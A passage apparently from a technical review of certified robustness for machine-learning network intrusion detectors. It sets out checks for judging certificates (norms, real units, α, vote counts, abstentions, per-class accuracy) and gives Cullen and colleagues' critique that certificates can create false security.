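With p = 2 and q = ∞, this is the conversion used earlier for the operator's box. The table lists the other checks, with examples from the operator's case and the studies above.

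| Check | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Does the certificate use the same norm as the attacker's budget? | An L2 radius of 0.05 covers an L∞ budget of only 0.013 |
| Real units | How many bytes, packets or seconds does the radius allow? | Under min-max scaling on UNSW-NB15, 0.187 allows 2.7 million extra bytes if nothing else changes |
| Features that may move | Can the attacker change one of these without changing others? | An extra packet also alters gaps and rates, which Li's certificate holds fixed |
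| α | How many invalid certificates does this allow in a day? | Up to 10,000 at α = 0.001 if the operator certifies every flow |
| N | What is the largest radius that this many votes can certify? | 0.46 for 200 votes at σ = 0.25 |
| Abstentions | Do they count as errors, and what does the live system do with them? | Li counts them as errors, but a live system might let the flows pass |
| Classes | What is the certified accuracy for each type of attack? | From 18% to 100% among the attack types in RT-IoT2022 |

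One detector can appear more robust than another just because it was tested with more votes. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of noisy copies, N, from 1,000 to 10,000, the average radius for ACID's harmless traffic rose from 0.31 to 0.48. A comparison of two detectors therefore needs to use the same N and α for both.

Li's results are based on at most 40 flows per class, so they are uncertain by about 15 percentage points for each class. Of the 160 test flows from CIC-IDS-2018, 22 were duplicates, but removing them changed certified accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

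Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius means little unless the user knows how far apart the data points are. The operator can check by looking for real harmless flows inside the certified regions of malicious ones. Each one found is a proven false alarm, because the detector must give it the same label as the attack.

They also ask researchers to report memory, running time and how well the work divides among processors. The annual neural network verification competition compares verifiers on shared hardware, but it doesn't include randomized smoothing or Lipschitz-limited networks, so an operator who wants to compare all three approaches has to run their own tests.

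### Whether a certificate gives false security

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate can't be used to distinguish a clean input from an attacked one. A malicious flow may have a valid certificate for the label "malicious", but if an attacker alters it enough, the altered flow may have an equally valid certificate for "harmless".

An extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives one class a probability of 75%. With σ = 0.25, every input would have a certified radius of 0.17. If that class were "harmless", the classifier would have a certified accuracy of more than 99% on the operator's traffic but would never detect an attack. Reporting certified accuracy separately for malicious flows exposes this failure.

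A certificate on a live flow still gives some information if the attacker stays within the budget. If the flow is labelled "harmless" and the certified radius covers the budget, any alteration gained the attacker nothing, as with the certified filter in front of the vote. But the attacker can exceed the budget, and the detector can't identify when that happens.

The earlier BARS test by Wang and colleagues treats a small certified radius as a sign that an input may have been altered, and it caught every altered flow with a threshold of 0.15. Cullen and colleagues accept that altered inputs may tend to have smaller radii, because such inputs often lie near a decision boundary, but they regard this as a rule of thumb without theoretical support, useful at most for ranking inputs by risk.

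About 5% of the flows that the BARS test flagged for having a radius below 0.15 were harmless. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and harmless flows, the threshold flagged nearly 6% of the harmless ones, or about 570,000 a day at the operator's scale. Until someone runs an adaptive test that keeps altering each flow until its radius exceeds 0.15, analysts of live traffic should probably use small radii only to decide which flows to examine first.

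Radii can also help attackers search for evasions, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model.

Cullen and colleagues worry more broadly that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other protection, turning certificates into security theatre. Defenders of certification can reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement, and that the methods are currently meant for technical users who understand the limits. Cullen and colleagues agree that certificates can improve security, but they think complacency is likely, especially when non-technical managers rely on the results. They compare the problem to differential privacy, where formal guarantees can turn into advertising. The mathematical limits of certificates are certain, but the harm from misunderstanding them is only plausible, because Cullen and colleagues offer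 no measurements of how security teams respond to certificates.
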